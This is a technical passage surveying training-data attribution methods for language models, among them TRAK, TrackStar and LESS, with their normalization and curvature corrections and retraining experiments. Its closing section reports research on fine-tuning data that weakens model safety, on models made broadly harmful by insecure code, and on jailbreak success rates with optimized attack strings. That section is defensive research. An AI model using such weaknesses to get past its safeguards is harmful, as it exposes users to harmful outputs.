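- *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) transferred rankings between models and compared the effects of removing the most and least influential 20% of examples. The target's own ranking generally worked best. Within the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 model families, transfer from one size to another could work better than the reverse, and larger proxies weren't consistently better.
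- *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used a ranking from a model with 1 billion parameters to choose examples to rewrite for three other models. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with the target's own ranking.

Size doesn't reliably predict how well a proxy works, so it makes sense to compare the proxy's ranking with the target's on a few queries before relying on it.

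### Working out a budget

The best purchase depends on how the cost of training compares with the cost of computing gradients. Park and colleagues report total times on one A100 for TRAK and for datamodels, whose time is almost all training. If the TRAK totals include training, dividing by the number of networks gives this rough split:

| Data | Training one network | Gradients and scoring | Saved by reusing a run |
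|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 50% |
| ImageNet | 17.5 minutes | 11.7 minutes | 60% |
| QNLI | 8.8 minutes | 55 minutes | 14% |

In 55 minutes on CIFAR-10, one can train and score either 55 networks with one checkpoint each or ten networks with ten checkpoints each (5 minutes of training and 50 of scoring). The ten networks have a measured LDS of 0.350, but the LDS of the 55 networks has to be estimated. The published scores for 20 and 100 networks, 0.271 and 0.413, suggest a c of about 50, although their settings may differ slightly. Starting from 0.355 for 100 networks, the formula predicts 0.355 × √((1 + 50/100)/(1 + 50/55)) ≈ 0.31 for 55. Using ten checkpoints from each of ten networks is therefore the better choice here, and this holds for any c from 30 to 100.

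Early stopping isn't worthwhile with these training times. Stopping 100 networks after 10 epochs takes 70 minutes and gives an LDS of 0.265, while the formula predicts about 0.29 for 70 fully trained networks. Using a larger projection can be much more efficient than training more networks. With 100 networks, going from 1,000 to 4,000 coordinates raised the LDS from 0.308 to 0.355, and the formula suggests that reaching 0.355 with 1,000 coordinates would take about 400 networks.

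On QNLI, a new run takes only 16% more compute than another checkpoint from an existing run, so independent runs are the natural choice. The scores for 10 and 100 networks suggest a c of about 13, so the gains from averaging more networks level off sooner than on CIFAR-10.

Estimating c for a new model doesn't require retraining on test subsets, because it depends only on how well scores from different networks agree. If the scores from two independent networks have an ordinary correlation r across the training examples, then c is (1 − r)/r. This leads to a short procedure:

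1. Train two networks on random halves, score the same queries with both, and calculate r for each query. Use the average.
2. Score the queries again with one of the networks and a new random matrix. If the two lists from this network agree hardly better than the lists from different networks, projection noise is the main problem. Increase k and retune the ridge term before training anything else.
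3. Otherwise, calculate c. An ensemble of c networks reaches 71% of the highest possible LDS, and one of 3c networks reaches 87%. With r = 0.1, for example, c is 9, so 9 and 27 networks would be needed.
4. If training is a large part of the cost, train five to ten networks and take several late checkpoints from each. If gradients are the larger part, use one checkpoint per network.

Two networks give an unreliable estimate when r is close to zero. Vary and colleagues predicted the LDS of larger ensembles to within 0.008 from two members in most of their tests, but needed five members for single-network TRAK on CIFAR-10.

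A second pretraining run is usually impractical for a large language model, but checkpoints from the first may already be saved. Scoring every document at another checkpoint still takes a forward and backward pass through all the text, about as much computation as training on it once. Scoring only a few million candidate documents makes extra checkpoints practical, but averaging over them can't remove the noise from the run's single seed.

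## Correcting and normalizing gradients for language models

Averaging over checkpoints reduces noise but can't remove errors that every checkpoint shares. Applying TRAK's image-classifier method to a large language model and its pretraining data produces three such errors. First, a few parameters have much larger gradients than the rest and dominate every inner product. Second, long or unusual documents have large gradients overall, so they rank near the top for unrelated queries. Third, when all the queries follow one template, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", their gradients mostly reflect the template, so the top documents tend to resemble it and often have nothing to do with the college.

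These errors matter more in a larger collection. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with 300 distractors to 0.001 with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. If one irrelevant sentence in 1,000 has a gradient large enough to outrank the right one, the right sentence would usually still come first among 300 distractors, but it would rank around 19,600th in the full collection.

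TRAK's equal weighting of tokens explains part of this failure. The rest comes from the scale of the gradients. Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed TrackStar to correct for that scale.

### TrackStar's score

TrackStar turns every text z into a vector

G(z) = R^(−½) Pᵀ (∇L(z; θ)/√V),

scales that vector to length one, and scores a training text by the inner product of its vector with the query's.

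The calculation starts with ∇L, the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter except the token embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. The loss is summed over all the tokens for a training text, but only over the answer's tokens for a query.

The second-moment correction divides each parameter's gradient by √V, where V is the average of that parameter's squared gradient. Optimizers such as Adam and Adafactor already track V. The division puts the parameters on a common scale. It applies to both the query and training gradients, so each parameter's contribution to their inner product is divided by V. This amounts to inverting only the diagonal of a Gauss–Newton curvature matrix. TrackStar applies the correction before projection, because projection mixes many parameters into each coordinate and spreads outliers across the coordinates.

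The two-sided projection Pᵀ reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers, in 16 blocks of 4,096. Accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model was still rising at that size, but the stored gradients for C4 already took 87 TB, which corresponds to four bytes per number.

R is a mixed curvature matrix:

R = λR_eval + (1 − λ)R_train.

Here λ sets the mixture of R_train and R_eval and is not the ridge term. R_train is the matrix TRAK uses, built from the projected gradients of training texts, and R_eval is built the same way from the queries. Inverting R_train suppresses directions that are common in the training data, but it does little to suppress a query template, which is rare in web text. Including R_eval suppresses whatever the queries have in common. Using R_eval alone would greatly magnify directions that seldom occur in the queries, and with few queries it might have no inverse. Adding R_train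 prevents both problems, much as a ridge term would.

Chang and colleagues chose λ so that the queries determine roughly the 1,000 strongest directions. To do this, they made the thousandth-largest singular values of λR_eval and (1 − λ)R_train about equal, which gave λ = 0.90 for Wikipedia sentences and λ = 0.99 for C4. C4's documents are longer and have larger gradients, so R_train is larger and needs a smaller weight, 1 − λ.

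Unit normalization then turns the score into a cosine similarity. Scaling the query's vector multiplies all of that query's scores by the same factor, so only the scaling of the training texts' vectors affects the ranking. Barshan and colleagues introduced an equivalent idea in 2020 as relative influence, which favours examples that change the query's loss a lot for a given change in the overall loss.

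### What each correction does to a ranking

Suppose a model has only two parameters, so no projection is needed, and gradients for the second parameter are typically ten times larger than for the first. Then √V is (1, 10). The second-moment correction changes the query's gradient from (4, 20) to (4, 2). On this corrected scale, the queries' shared template points along (1, 1), R_eval has rows (9, 8) and (8, 9), and R_train is the identity matrix. With λ = 0.5, R has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and R^(−½) has rows (2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2)/3.

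The table applies the corrections one after another, from left to right:

| Training text | Gradient | Plain inner product | Divided by √V | With R as well | With unit normalization as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the fact | (2, 0) | 8 | 8 | 2.67 | 0.89 |
| Template with another fact | (2, 20) | 408 | 12 | 1.33 | 0.71 |
| Long, mostly irrelevant | (10, 140) | 2,840 | 68 | 4.00 | 0.32 |
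| Irrelevant, large second gradient | (−2, 40) | 792 | 0 | −5.33 | −0.62 |

The text that states the fact starts last and moves up one place with each correction. The second-moment correction eliminates the text that scored well only because of the outlying parameter. The mixed matrix moves the correct text above the one that only shares the template, and unit normalization moves it above the long one. Normalizing without the mixed matrix would rank the template text first, with a score of 0.95 against 0.89.

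### The tail-patch test

Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on many subsets of its data is infeasible, so Chang and colleagues used tail-patching, a test that needs less compute. They trained the final model for one extra step on a single retrieved text, using the pretraining settings. The tail-patch score is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer, averaged over each query's top ten texts and over 5,415 factual queries.

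The test measures the effect of adding a text at the end of training, which can differ from the effect of leaving it out from the start. If the training data state a fact thousands of times, one more copy may barely change the answer even though the earlier copies were essential. Chang and colleagues found some saturation of this kind. The texts TrackStar selected raised the probability of the right answer by 0.69% for facts the model already predicted correctly, and by 1.42% for the others.

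The tail-patch test is also close to what a gradient method calculates, because one training step changes the query's loss, to first order, by the inner product of the query's gradient and the parameter update. A good tail-patch score is therefore weaker evidence than a good LDS.

### Which corrections matter

Chang and colleagues removed the corrections in turn and searched the 19.6 million sentences with each version. In the table, "Ordinary R" means R_train without the queries' part.

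| Version | Mean reciprocal rank | Right sentence in top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| Inner product of loss gradients | 0.064 | 11.4% | +0.35% |
| Unit normalization only | 0.266 | 35.8% | +0.65% |
| Unit normalization, ordinary R | 0.290 | 39.9% | +0.85% |
| Unit normalization, √V | 0.300 | 41.3% | +0.71% |
| Unit normalization, √V, ordinary R | 0.295 | 40.6% | +0.87% |
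| TrackStar, with mixed R | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90% |

Unit normalization makes the largest difference, raising the mean reciprocal rank fourfold. In the search, the two curvature corrections, R and √V, are largely interchangeable, since using both is no better than using either one. In the tail-patch test, R helps more than √V. The score is 0.71% with √V but not R, 0.85% with R but not √V, and 0.87% with both.

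A short calculation explains why √V adds so little. Let F be the curvature matrix of the raw gradients, and treat V as a diagonal matrix. The corrected gradients have the curvature matrix V^(−½)FV^(−½), whose inverse is V^½F⁻¹V^½. The score is then

(V^(−½)g)ᵀ (V^½F⁻¹V^½) (V^(−½)g′) = gᵀF⁻¹g′,

and V cancels. In the two-parameter example, a curvature matrix computed from the raw gradients would have given the same final column. So once R is in place, the second-moment correction can help only because of the projection and the division into blocks, by keeping a few large parameters from filling the projected coordinates with noise.

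The mixed matrix mainly helps find sentences that state the fact. It raises the mean reciprocal rank by about a quarter but the tail-patch score by only 0.03 percentage points. Even sentences known to state the facts had a tail-patch score of only 0.52%.

Normalization matters even more on C4, whose documents can be 2,048 tokens long. Here all three versions include the second-moment correction:

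| Version | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Unit normalization | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

Unit normalization improves the tail-patch score, which is a little surprising because a longer gradient should produce a larger change. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalization must be removing noise. Another possible reason is that Adafactor, the optimizer they used, normally limits the size of each update, so a longer gradient may not produce a larger step.

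### LESS: following Adam's updates

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used similar gradient features to choose fine-tuning data. Given a few sample questions from a benchmark, LESS picks the 5% of a pool of 270,000 instruction examples that should help most with that benchmark. It works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune LoRA adapters on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, and save a checkpoint and Adam's running averages after each epoch.
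2. At each checkpoint, calculate the update Γ(z) that Adam would make if it trained on example z next. Project it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Average the projected loss gradients of the sample questions.
4. Add up the cosine similarities over the checkpoints, weighting each by its learning rate:

score = Σ ηₜ cos(∇L(q; θₜ), Γ(z; θₜ)).

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains that LESS applies Adam's correction only to the training example's gradient, leaving the query's gradient unchanged. This follows from the first-order effect of a training step on the query's loss, because the optimizer changes the update but not the loss function. LESS therefore divides each parameter's contribution to the inner product by roughly √V, whereas TrackStar divides it by V. A parameter whose gradients are ten times larger than another's contributes 100 times as much to a plain inner product,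 about ten times as much in LESS, and the same amount in TrackStar.

Adam's update also contains momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. Momentum contributes equally to every candidate's update before the division by that candidate's own second-moment estimate. TrackStar has no momentum term, and Adafactor had not stored any momentum.

Length causes the opposite problem in LESS. Xia and colleagues average the loss over an example's tokens and found that longer examples then have smaller gradients. Suppose every token's gradient has norm 1 and the gradients are unrelated. The gradients of 400 tokens then sum to a vector of norm about √400 = 20, but their average has a norm of only about 0.05. Averaging therefore favours short documents, whereas summing favours long ones. Real token gradients within a document are related, so the square-root rule may not hold exactly, but scaling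 each example's gradient to unit norm removes the differences in magnitude whether the loss is summed or averaged.

Xia and colleagues measured what this does to the selected data by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on it. The benchmarks are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, TyDiQA, which has questions in several languages, and BBH, which tests reasoning:

| Benchmark | Random 5% | Selected by inner product | Selected by cosine |
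|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 |

Without normalization, selection was worse than random on two of the three benchmarks. For BBH, it chose examples about a fifth as long as those chosen with cosine similarity.

Correcting the gradients for Adam mattered less. In a separate comparison, where warm-up training used the whole pool, the average benchmark score was 50.5 with Adam's updates and 49.7 with ordinary gradients. Keeping only the sign of each gradient coordinate, which approximates Adam's behaviour early in training, gave 47.8. Using one checkpoint instead of four lowered the average from 49.3 to 47.8.

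### What normalization gives up

The effect of removing an example depends on the length of its gradient, which a cosine discards. Suppose one document has a cosine of 0.5 with the query and a length of 1, and another has a cosine of 0.25 and a length of 10. The influence formula gives them effects of 0.5 and 2.5, so the document with the lower cosine has five times the predicted effect. Adding up cosines over a group of documents also doesn't predict the effect of removing the group. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the formula behind LESS can't be used to predict the effect of leaving out an example beyond a single training step.

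Normalization also penalizes documents that cover many subjects. If a page has 20 sentences with unrelated gradients of equal length, and one of them matches the query perfectly, the page's cosine is 1/√20 ≈ 0.22. The same sentence on a page of its own, with the same gradient, would have a cosine of 1. Repetition isn't penalized, because repeating a sentence lengthens the gradient without changing its direction. Chang and colleagues found repetitive pages among TrackStar's results. For a question about the language of the word "Présent", the third-ranked page repeated a notice about text being available in English.

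The mixed matrix makes the score less like an estimate of the effect of removing an example. R_train approximates the curvature of the training loss, which helps determine how the parameters would move if we deleted an example. R_eval doesn't affect that movement. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the data mixture are separate interventions, and that an estimate for one isn't evidence about another.

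Keeping both kinds of score takes only one extra number per document, the length of its vector before normalization. Multiplying the cosine by that length recovers the unnormalized score. For a removal estimate, R should also contain only training gradients.

The developers of *Bergson* have since tested TrackStar against retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it 400 times, and computed the LDS for 50 queries:

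| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. TrackStar kept 1,024 numbers per layer module while EK-FAC used full gradients, so this comparison can't separate how much of the gap comes from normalization and how much from compression. The developers consider TrackStar's result consistent with its compression. Testing TrackStar without unit normalization on the same retrained models would show how much of the gap normalization causes.

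Scoring individual tokens avoids some of these problems. Xia and colleagues argue that the bias toward short examples is a reason to select tokens instead of whole sequences, though in 2024 they thought token selection required too much computation. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues on toxic outputs. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Penalizing about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, after subtracting the influence on non-toxic queries, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

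### Newer tests of the corrections

Recent evidence for accounting for the optimizer is strong, although it comes from more elaborate methods than dividing by √V. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed single examples from single training steps, finished the training, and recorded the change in loss. They then predicted these changes in two ways, once by treating the optimizer as plain gradient descent and once by following AdamW, the version of Adam that actually trained the models:

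| Model and learning rate | Correlation, plain gradient descent | Correlation, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Removing an example also changes Adam's running averages, which affect every later step. The method tracks those changes, while TrackStar and LESS treat the averages as fixed. The results show that ignoring Adam causes large errors, but not how much a correction with fixed averages reduces them.

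*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap with a method that estimates each example's contribution during training. The correlation with true contributions under Adam was about 0.11 for scores that assumed plain gradient descent and above 0.99 for Adam-aware scores. The paper defines contributions with the optimizer's state held fixed, which makes them easier to predict than the results of retraining.

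The optimizer matters much less in tests that only search for relevant examples. Kachler and colleagues ran a fact-finding test on the language model Pythia-1B, in which LESS recovered 50% of the relevant texts and a simpler gradient-similarity method recovered 49%. DataInf, which approximates the inverse curvature of the adapters, recovered 47%. It did far worse than the other two at picking out 66 toxic examples from a pool of 10,000, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.152, compared with 0.659 for LESS and 0.631 for the simpler method. Kachler and colleagues leave the inverse curvature out of their own scores because estimating it can be unstable. TrackStar approximates curvature differently, so DataInf's failure doesn't imply that TrackStar's curvature matrix would fail too.

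*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tests how much the corrections change the ranking. It compares raw, unit-length, Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients for seven models fine-tuned on five datasets. The full rankings from plain gradient similarity and from the Hessian-adjusted method were almost uncorrelated on average, yet one method's scores could predict which of two documents the other would rank higher.

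It seems more likely that accuracy is high and the average correlation is near zero because the correlation is positive for some queries and negative for others. The pairwise test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that exactly reverses another's ranking counts as a perfect predictor of it. For one query, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. When adding a curvature correction, it therefore helps to check on a few queries that the most helpful documents haven't moved to the bottom of the list.

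None of the standard corrections removes the effect of format. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data. The average cosine between gradients, adjusted for noise, was about 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same kind of answer and about zero for the same benchmark with different kinds of answer. This held for models from four families and throughout pretraining.

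The examples that LESS selected show the same pattern. For MMLU, which has lettered answers, LESS chose examples with lettered answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the pool would predict. Xia and colleagues had argued that LESS looks past surface features to the kind of reasoning involved. They cited a case in which it matched a Bengali question with an English one of the same type. Both can be true, since the two questions share a format as well as a type of reasoning. Kim and colleagues also point out that training on the right format may improve a benchmark score.

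Kim and colleagues did not use a curvature matrix. R_eval should suppress a format that all the queries share, as it suppresses a template, so a shared format may affect TrackStar less than it affects LESS, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Current software

*Bergson* (2026) includes the first open-source implementation of TrackStar, and its settings correspond closely to the terms of the formula. Users can choose Adam's or Adafactor's second moments or none, select one of several curvature matrices, and turn unit normalization on or off. The library can store gradients for later queries, or score each training text immediately and save only the scores. On one machine with eight A100s, it computed plain gradient inner products for a model with 72 billion parameters and ran EK-FAC on models with up to 14 billion.

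*dattri-LLM* (2026) offers LESS, TracIn, EK-FAC and Deng and colleagues' AdamW method. It can capture per-example gradients from the user's existing training loop, so the optimizer's state is available at the same time as the gradients.

The optimizer state is often missing for a model someone else trained. *GRASP* (2026) lacked it for saved pretraining checkpoints, so it ran LESS without Adam's correction, keeping only the projection, the cosine and the learning-rate weights. A user without the state can estimate V by averaging squared gradients over a sample of the training data. √V added little to TrackStar once R was in place, so computing a curvature matrix and normalizing the gradients should recover most of the benefit for searching.

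## Reading attribution scores for a language model

A high score predicts that training on a document made the model's answer more likely, whether or not the document contains that answer. A sentence about Bulgarians coming from Bulgaria might help a model infer that a person from Korea is Korean. An encyclopedia entry that states the fact might have had no effect, because the model had already learned it elsewhere. The top-ranked documents are therefore often puzzling when read as citations, and ordinary text search is usually better at finding citations.

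### Stating a fact and causing an answer

Park and colleagues demonstrated the difference in 2023 with mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. They used FTRACE-TREX, a dataset that Akyürek and colleagues had built from encyclopedia abstracts, in which each passage is labeled with the facts it states. They fine-tuned the model to fill in a missing subject or object in each passage, then collected the facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The model had presumably learned these facts from the passages.

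For each of these facts, several methods ranked the passages that state it, mixed with 300 distractors. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.42 for TRAK, 0.09 for TracIn, and 0.77 for BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that does not use the model. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

Park and colleagues next chose 50 of the facts and removed passages in three different ways. After each removal they fine-tuned the original model again and averaged the results over eight runs:

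| Passages removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| Every passage labelled as stating one of the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

The model had answered all 50 correctly with the full training set of 1.56 million passages. After fine-tuning without any labelled passages, it still answered about 88% correctly. TRAK's larger effect can't come from removing more text, because BM25's selection was slightly larger.

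The experiment has no control that removes random passages, which makes the two smaller effects hard to interpret. Park and colleagues picked the 50 facts because a fine-tuned model got them right, so a newly trained model might miss a few even with all the data. The model also still got about two thirds of the facts right without the passages TRAK identified, so those passages were far from the only source.

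Park and colleagues offer three explanations for why the labelled passages mattered so little:

- The labels may contain errors, though they doubt that errors alone could produce such a large gap.
- The model may combine facts. "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt" together answer a question about which country has the largest pyramid, but neither would have the label for that fact.
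- The model may learn from the form of a sentence, as in the Bulgarian example.

They conclude that finding a source for a statement is a separate task from finding what caused a model to make it, and that only the second requires access to the model. However, the size of TRAK's effect depends on the implementation. Yu and colleagues ran retraining tests on the same dataset, and their layer-by-layer version of TRAK had a much smaller effect until they dropped the factor 1 − p.

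### What TrackStar finds in web text

Chang and colleagues made a similar comparison with TrackStar on their 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 160 billion tokens of text. They looked up facts first in Wikipedia sentences and then in all of C4, and measured influence by the tail-patch score, which is the effect of one extra training step.

C4 has no labels for facts, so a second language model judged whether each passage supported the answer. Chang and colleagues checked 200 of its judgements by hand and found that roughly one in eight was wrong. The comparison included Gecko, a text-embedding model that searches by meaning instead of by keyword:

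| Method | Mean reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | Mean reciprocal rank, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

Text search found fact-stating passages far more reliably, but the passages TrackStar selected had more than twice as much effect on the model. The pattern held on the Wikipedia sentences with two other wordings of the questions. The tail-patch test favours gradient methods, but the mT5 experiment used retraining and found a similar pattern, so the advantage probably isn't just a product of the test.

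Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages for each question by how they related to it. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 documents, nearly 40% of the passages stated the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of one name. Across all the questions, 62% of passages contained at least part of the answer, and these passages may simply make the model more likely to produce those words.

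Some individual results show what kind of help a passage can give:

| Fact | Highest-ranked passage | Likely connection |
|---|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa | Biography of an Ethiopian-American professor named Alemayehu | A first name suggests a country |
| Disneyland takes its name from Walt Disney | A page on how Gerlaw City got its name from Robert Gerlaw | The same relation between other names |
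| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch | His birth in Amsterdam | One step of inference |
| Cadillac began in Detroit | A podcast about bar gaming | None apparent |

A human reader guessed the connections in the last column, and it's easy to invent one for almost any pair of texts. An odd result could always be an error by the estimator. The share of passages that state the fact also fell for the most common facts. Chang and colleagues explain this partly by ambiguous questions and partly by saturation, since the model may have learned such facts so early that little gradient remains at the end of training.

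Attribution can also help explain answers marked wrong. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 answers that the dataset counted as errors. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were acceptable. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset expected "comedian". Most of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which is consistent with the model guessing from names and common associations.

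TrackStar became better at finding fact-stating text as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model saw more training data. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. Better-trained models may also have cleaner gradients, which would improve the search even if they learned facts in the same way. Even on the largest model, the text TrackStar retrieved still had more effect than sentences labelled as stating the fact.

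### Tests where the source is known

An unexpected passage near the top of a ranking could be real indirect evidence or plain error. *Under the Influence* (November 2026) separates the two as far as it can by controlling what the model had a chance to learn:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and filter every sentence with that property out of the training text.
2. Train one model on the full text and another on the filtered text.
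3. Keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Check how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for those items come from the filtered-out set.

The experiment used GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. It compared BM25, plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, the last three with compressed gradients and unit normalization. Each method ranked sentences by their score for the correct test sentence minus their score for an incorrect version of it.

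For facts, the filter removed every sentence it could find that named both halves of the fact, and for less common names it also removed sentences that named only one half. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts that its text supported, and only 261 of those disappeared after filtering. Some sentences probably escaped the filter under variant names, and the test offered a list of candidate answers, which makes guessing easier. Still, this is a second case, with a different model and dataset, in which most facts survived the removal of the text that appears to teach them.

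With the largest training set, target sentences made up at most 86% of the best method's top ten for constructions such as "There are few cars", 51% for question word order and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the maximum was 35% on general text and 26% on Wikipedia.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, presumably because the target sentences contain the word in question. It did badly on facts, but the contrastive scoring put it at a disadvantage there, because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France". BM25 improved substantially when it ranked by the correct sentence alone.

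Most of the other highly ranked sentences in the grammar tests had a plausible link to the target. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, is also an example of agreement between "boy" and "his". For facts on Wikipedia, K-FAC's top ten looked less convincing. Only 19% of the sentences named both halves of the fact, while 66% named just one. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the sentences, including some already counted in those two groups. *Under the Influence* attributes the fragments to unit normalization, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

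For reflexives, the share of target sentences was higher in models trained on less text, whereas TrackStar got better at finding passages that state facts as training increased. So larger models don't always rely on more direct evidence. The experiment used one random seed for each amount of training text, and none of its models was large by current standards, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between tasks.

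Retraining supports the idea that language models learn from indirect evidence, at least for grammar. Indirect evidence here means training sentences that don't contain the construction in question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used influence functions to find the most influential of these sentences for 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing them and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random sentences. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

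A low score is also easy to misread. One of Yu and colleagues' tests used invented facts, each the output of a made-up function. TRAK recovered about 90% of the relevant documents when each function had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the questions reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero, while BM25 still performed well because the function names were distinctive. Part of the drop with 50 documents may be legitimate, because the documents were redundant. But together they certainly caused the model's output, and a user who read only the top of TRAK's list would have missed most of them.

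### From documents to regions of a corpus

Even if individual scores are this noisy, averaging many of them may give a usable answer to a broader question. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* with OLMo3-7B, an open model whose training data is public. They sorted documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 regions such as "Social Life, Q&A Forum". They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each region, 5.68 million in total, and scored them with TrackStar against four benchmarks. Averaging 10,000 scores reduces independent noise a hundredfold, but it doesn't reduce errors shared by a whole region.

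SocialIQA, a benchmark of everyday social reasoning, had a different profile from the other three, which covered science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. Literature and Social Life had positive average scores for SocialIQA and negative ones for the other three, for which technical documentation was the strongest format. SocialIQA's profile correlated with each of the others at 0.22 or less, while the others correlated with one another at 0.53 or more.

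The region of documents that the classifiers labelled as both Literature and Customer Support is suspect, because it scored 16 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA. Squared standardized scores over 576 regions add up to about 576, and 16² is 256, so this region accounts for about 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's profile. Its scores for the two knowledge benchmarks were strongly negative, which by itself lowers SocialIQA's ordinary correlation with them by 0.16 to 0.20. Matlin and colleagues report that the contrast also appears in averages over whole topics and formats, but the averages for Literature and for Customer Support include this region too.

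To test the scores causally, they made the model unlearn documents. This means training it further so that it gets worse at predicting them. For each topic, they compared high-scoring documents with random documents from the same topic, a demanding control because both sets share a subject. The results were mixed:

| Benchmark | Extra damage from unlearning high-scoring documents |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Clear (p about 0.00001) |
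| MMLU STEM | Weak, significant on one test but not another |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Not significant |
| ARC-Challenge | Slightly less damage than random documents |

Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, highlights the clearest case, in which unlearning the most influential Literature documents lowered the SocialIQA score more than unlearning random Literature documents did. Only the SocialIQA map has strong causal support, because the test failed on the other benchmarks. Their maps could still be right, since many documents may support the same skill.

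The attribution also didn't match the test. The document gradients came from the base model and the benchmark gradients from its instruction-tuned version, whereas the unlearning used only the base model. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues call unlearning an imperfect proxy for never having trained on a document, because a model can recover a suppressed ability from other facts and can lose related knowledge. The whole project took about 37,000 GPU-hours, so few users could repeat it just to check a map.

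### Finding data that weakens safety

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions can make it easier to get harmful answers from a model. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used attribution to find the examples responsible. Its estimator, SimpleLoRIF, keeps LoRIF's compressed gradients but drops the curvature correction and uses only the last four blocks of the network, so it is essentially a fast gradient-similarity score. It processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

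Reddy and colleagues argue that curvature is unnecessary when only the ranking matters. That argument is weak as a general rule, because the LDS also depends only on ranking, and TRAK's LDS collapsed on CIFAR-2 without the inverse matrix. Experiments are therefore needed to justify omitting curvature.

The first experiment used models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the models' harmful answers to unrelated questions. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model, where chance is 50%. These figures are only suggestive, because both models had been trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and that alone could change the gradients.

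The second experiment is much stronger because it included retraining. Reddy and colleagues scored Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 unsafe responses, removed the top 20%, and fine-tuned four models on the rest with three seeds each. They compared this with random removal, with filtering by a language model that judged the text, and with an earlier gradient-based filter by He and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded when an attacker added an optimized string of characters:

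| Model | All data | Random removal | Language-model judge | Earlier gradient filter | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
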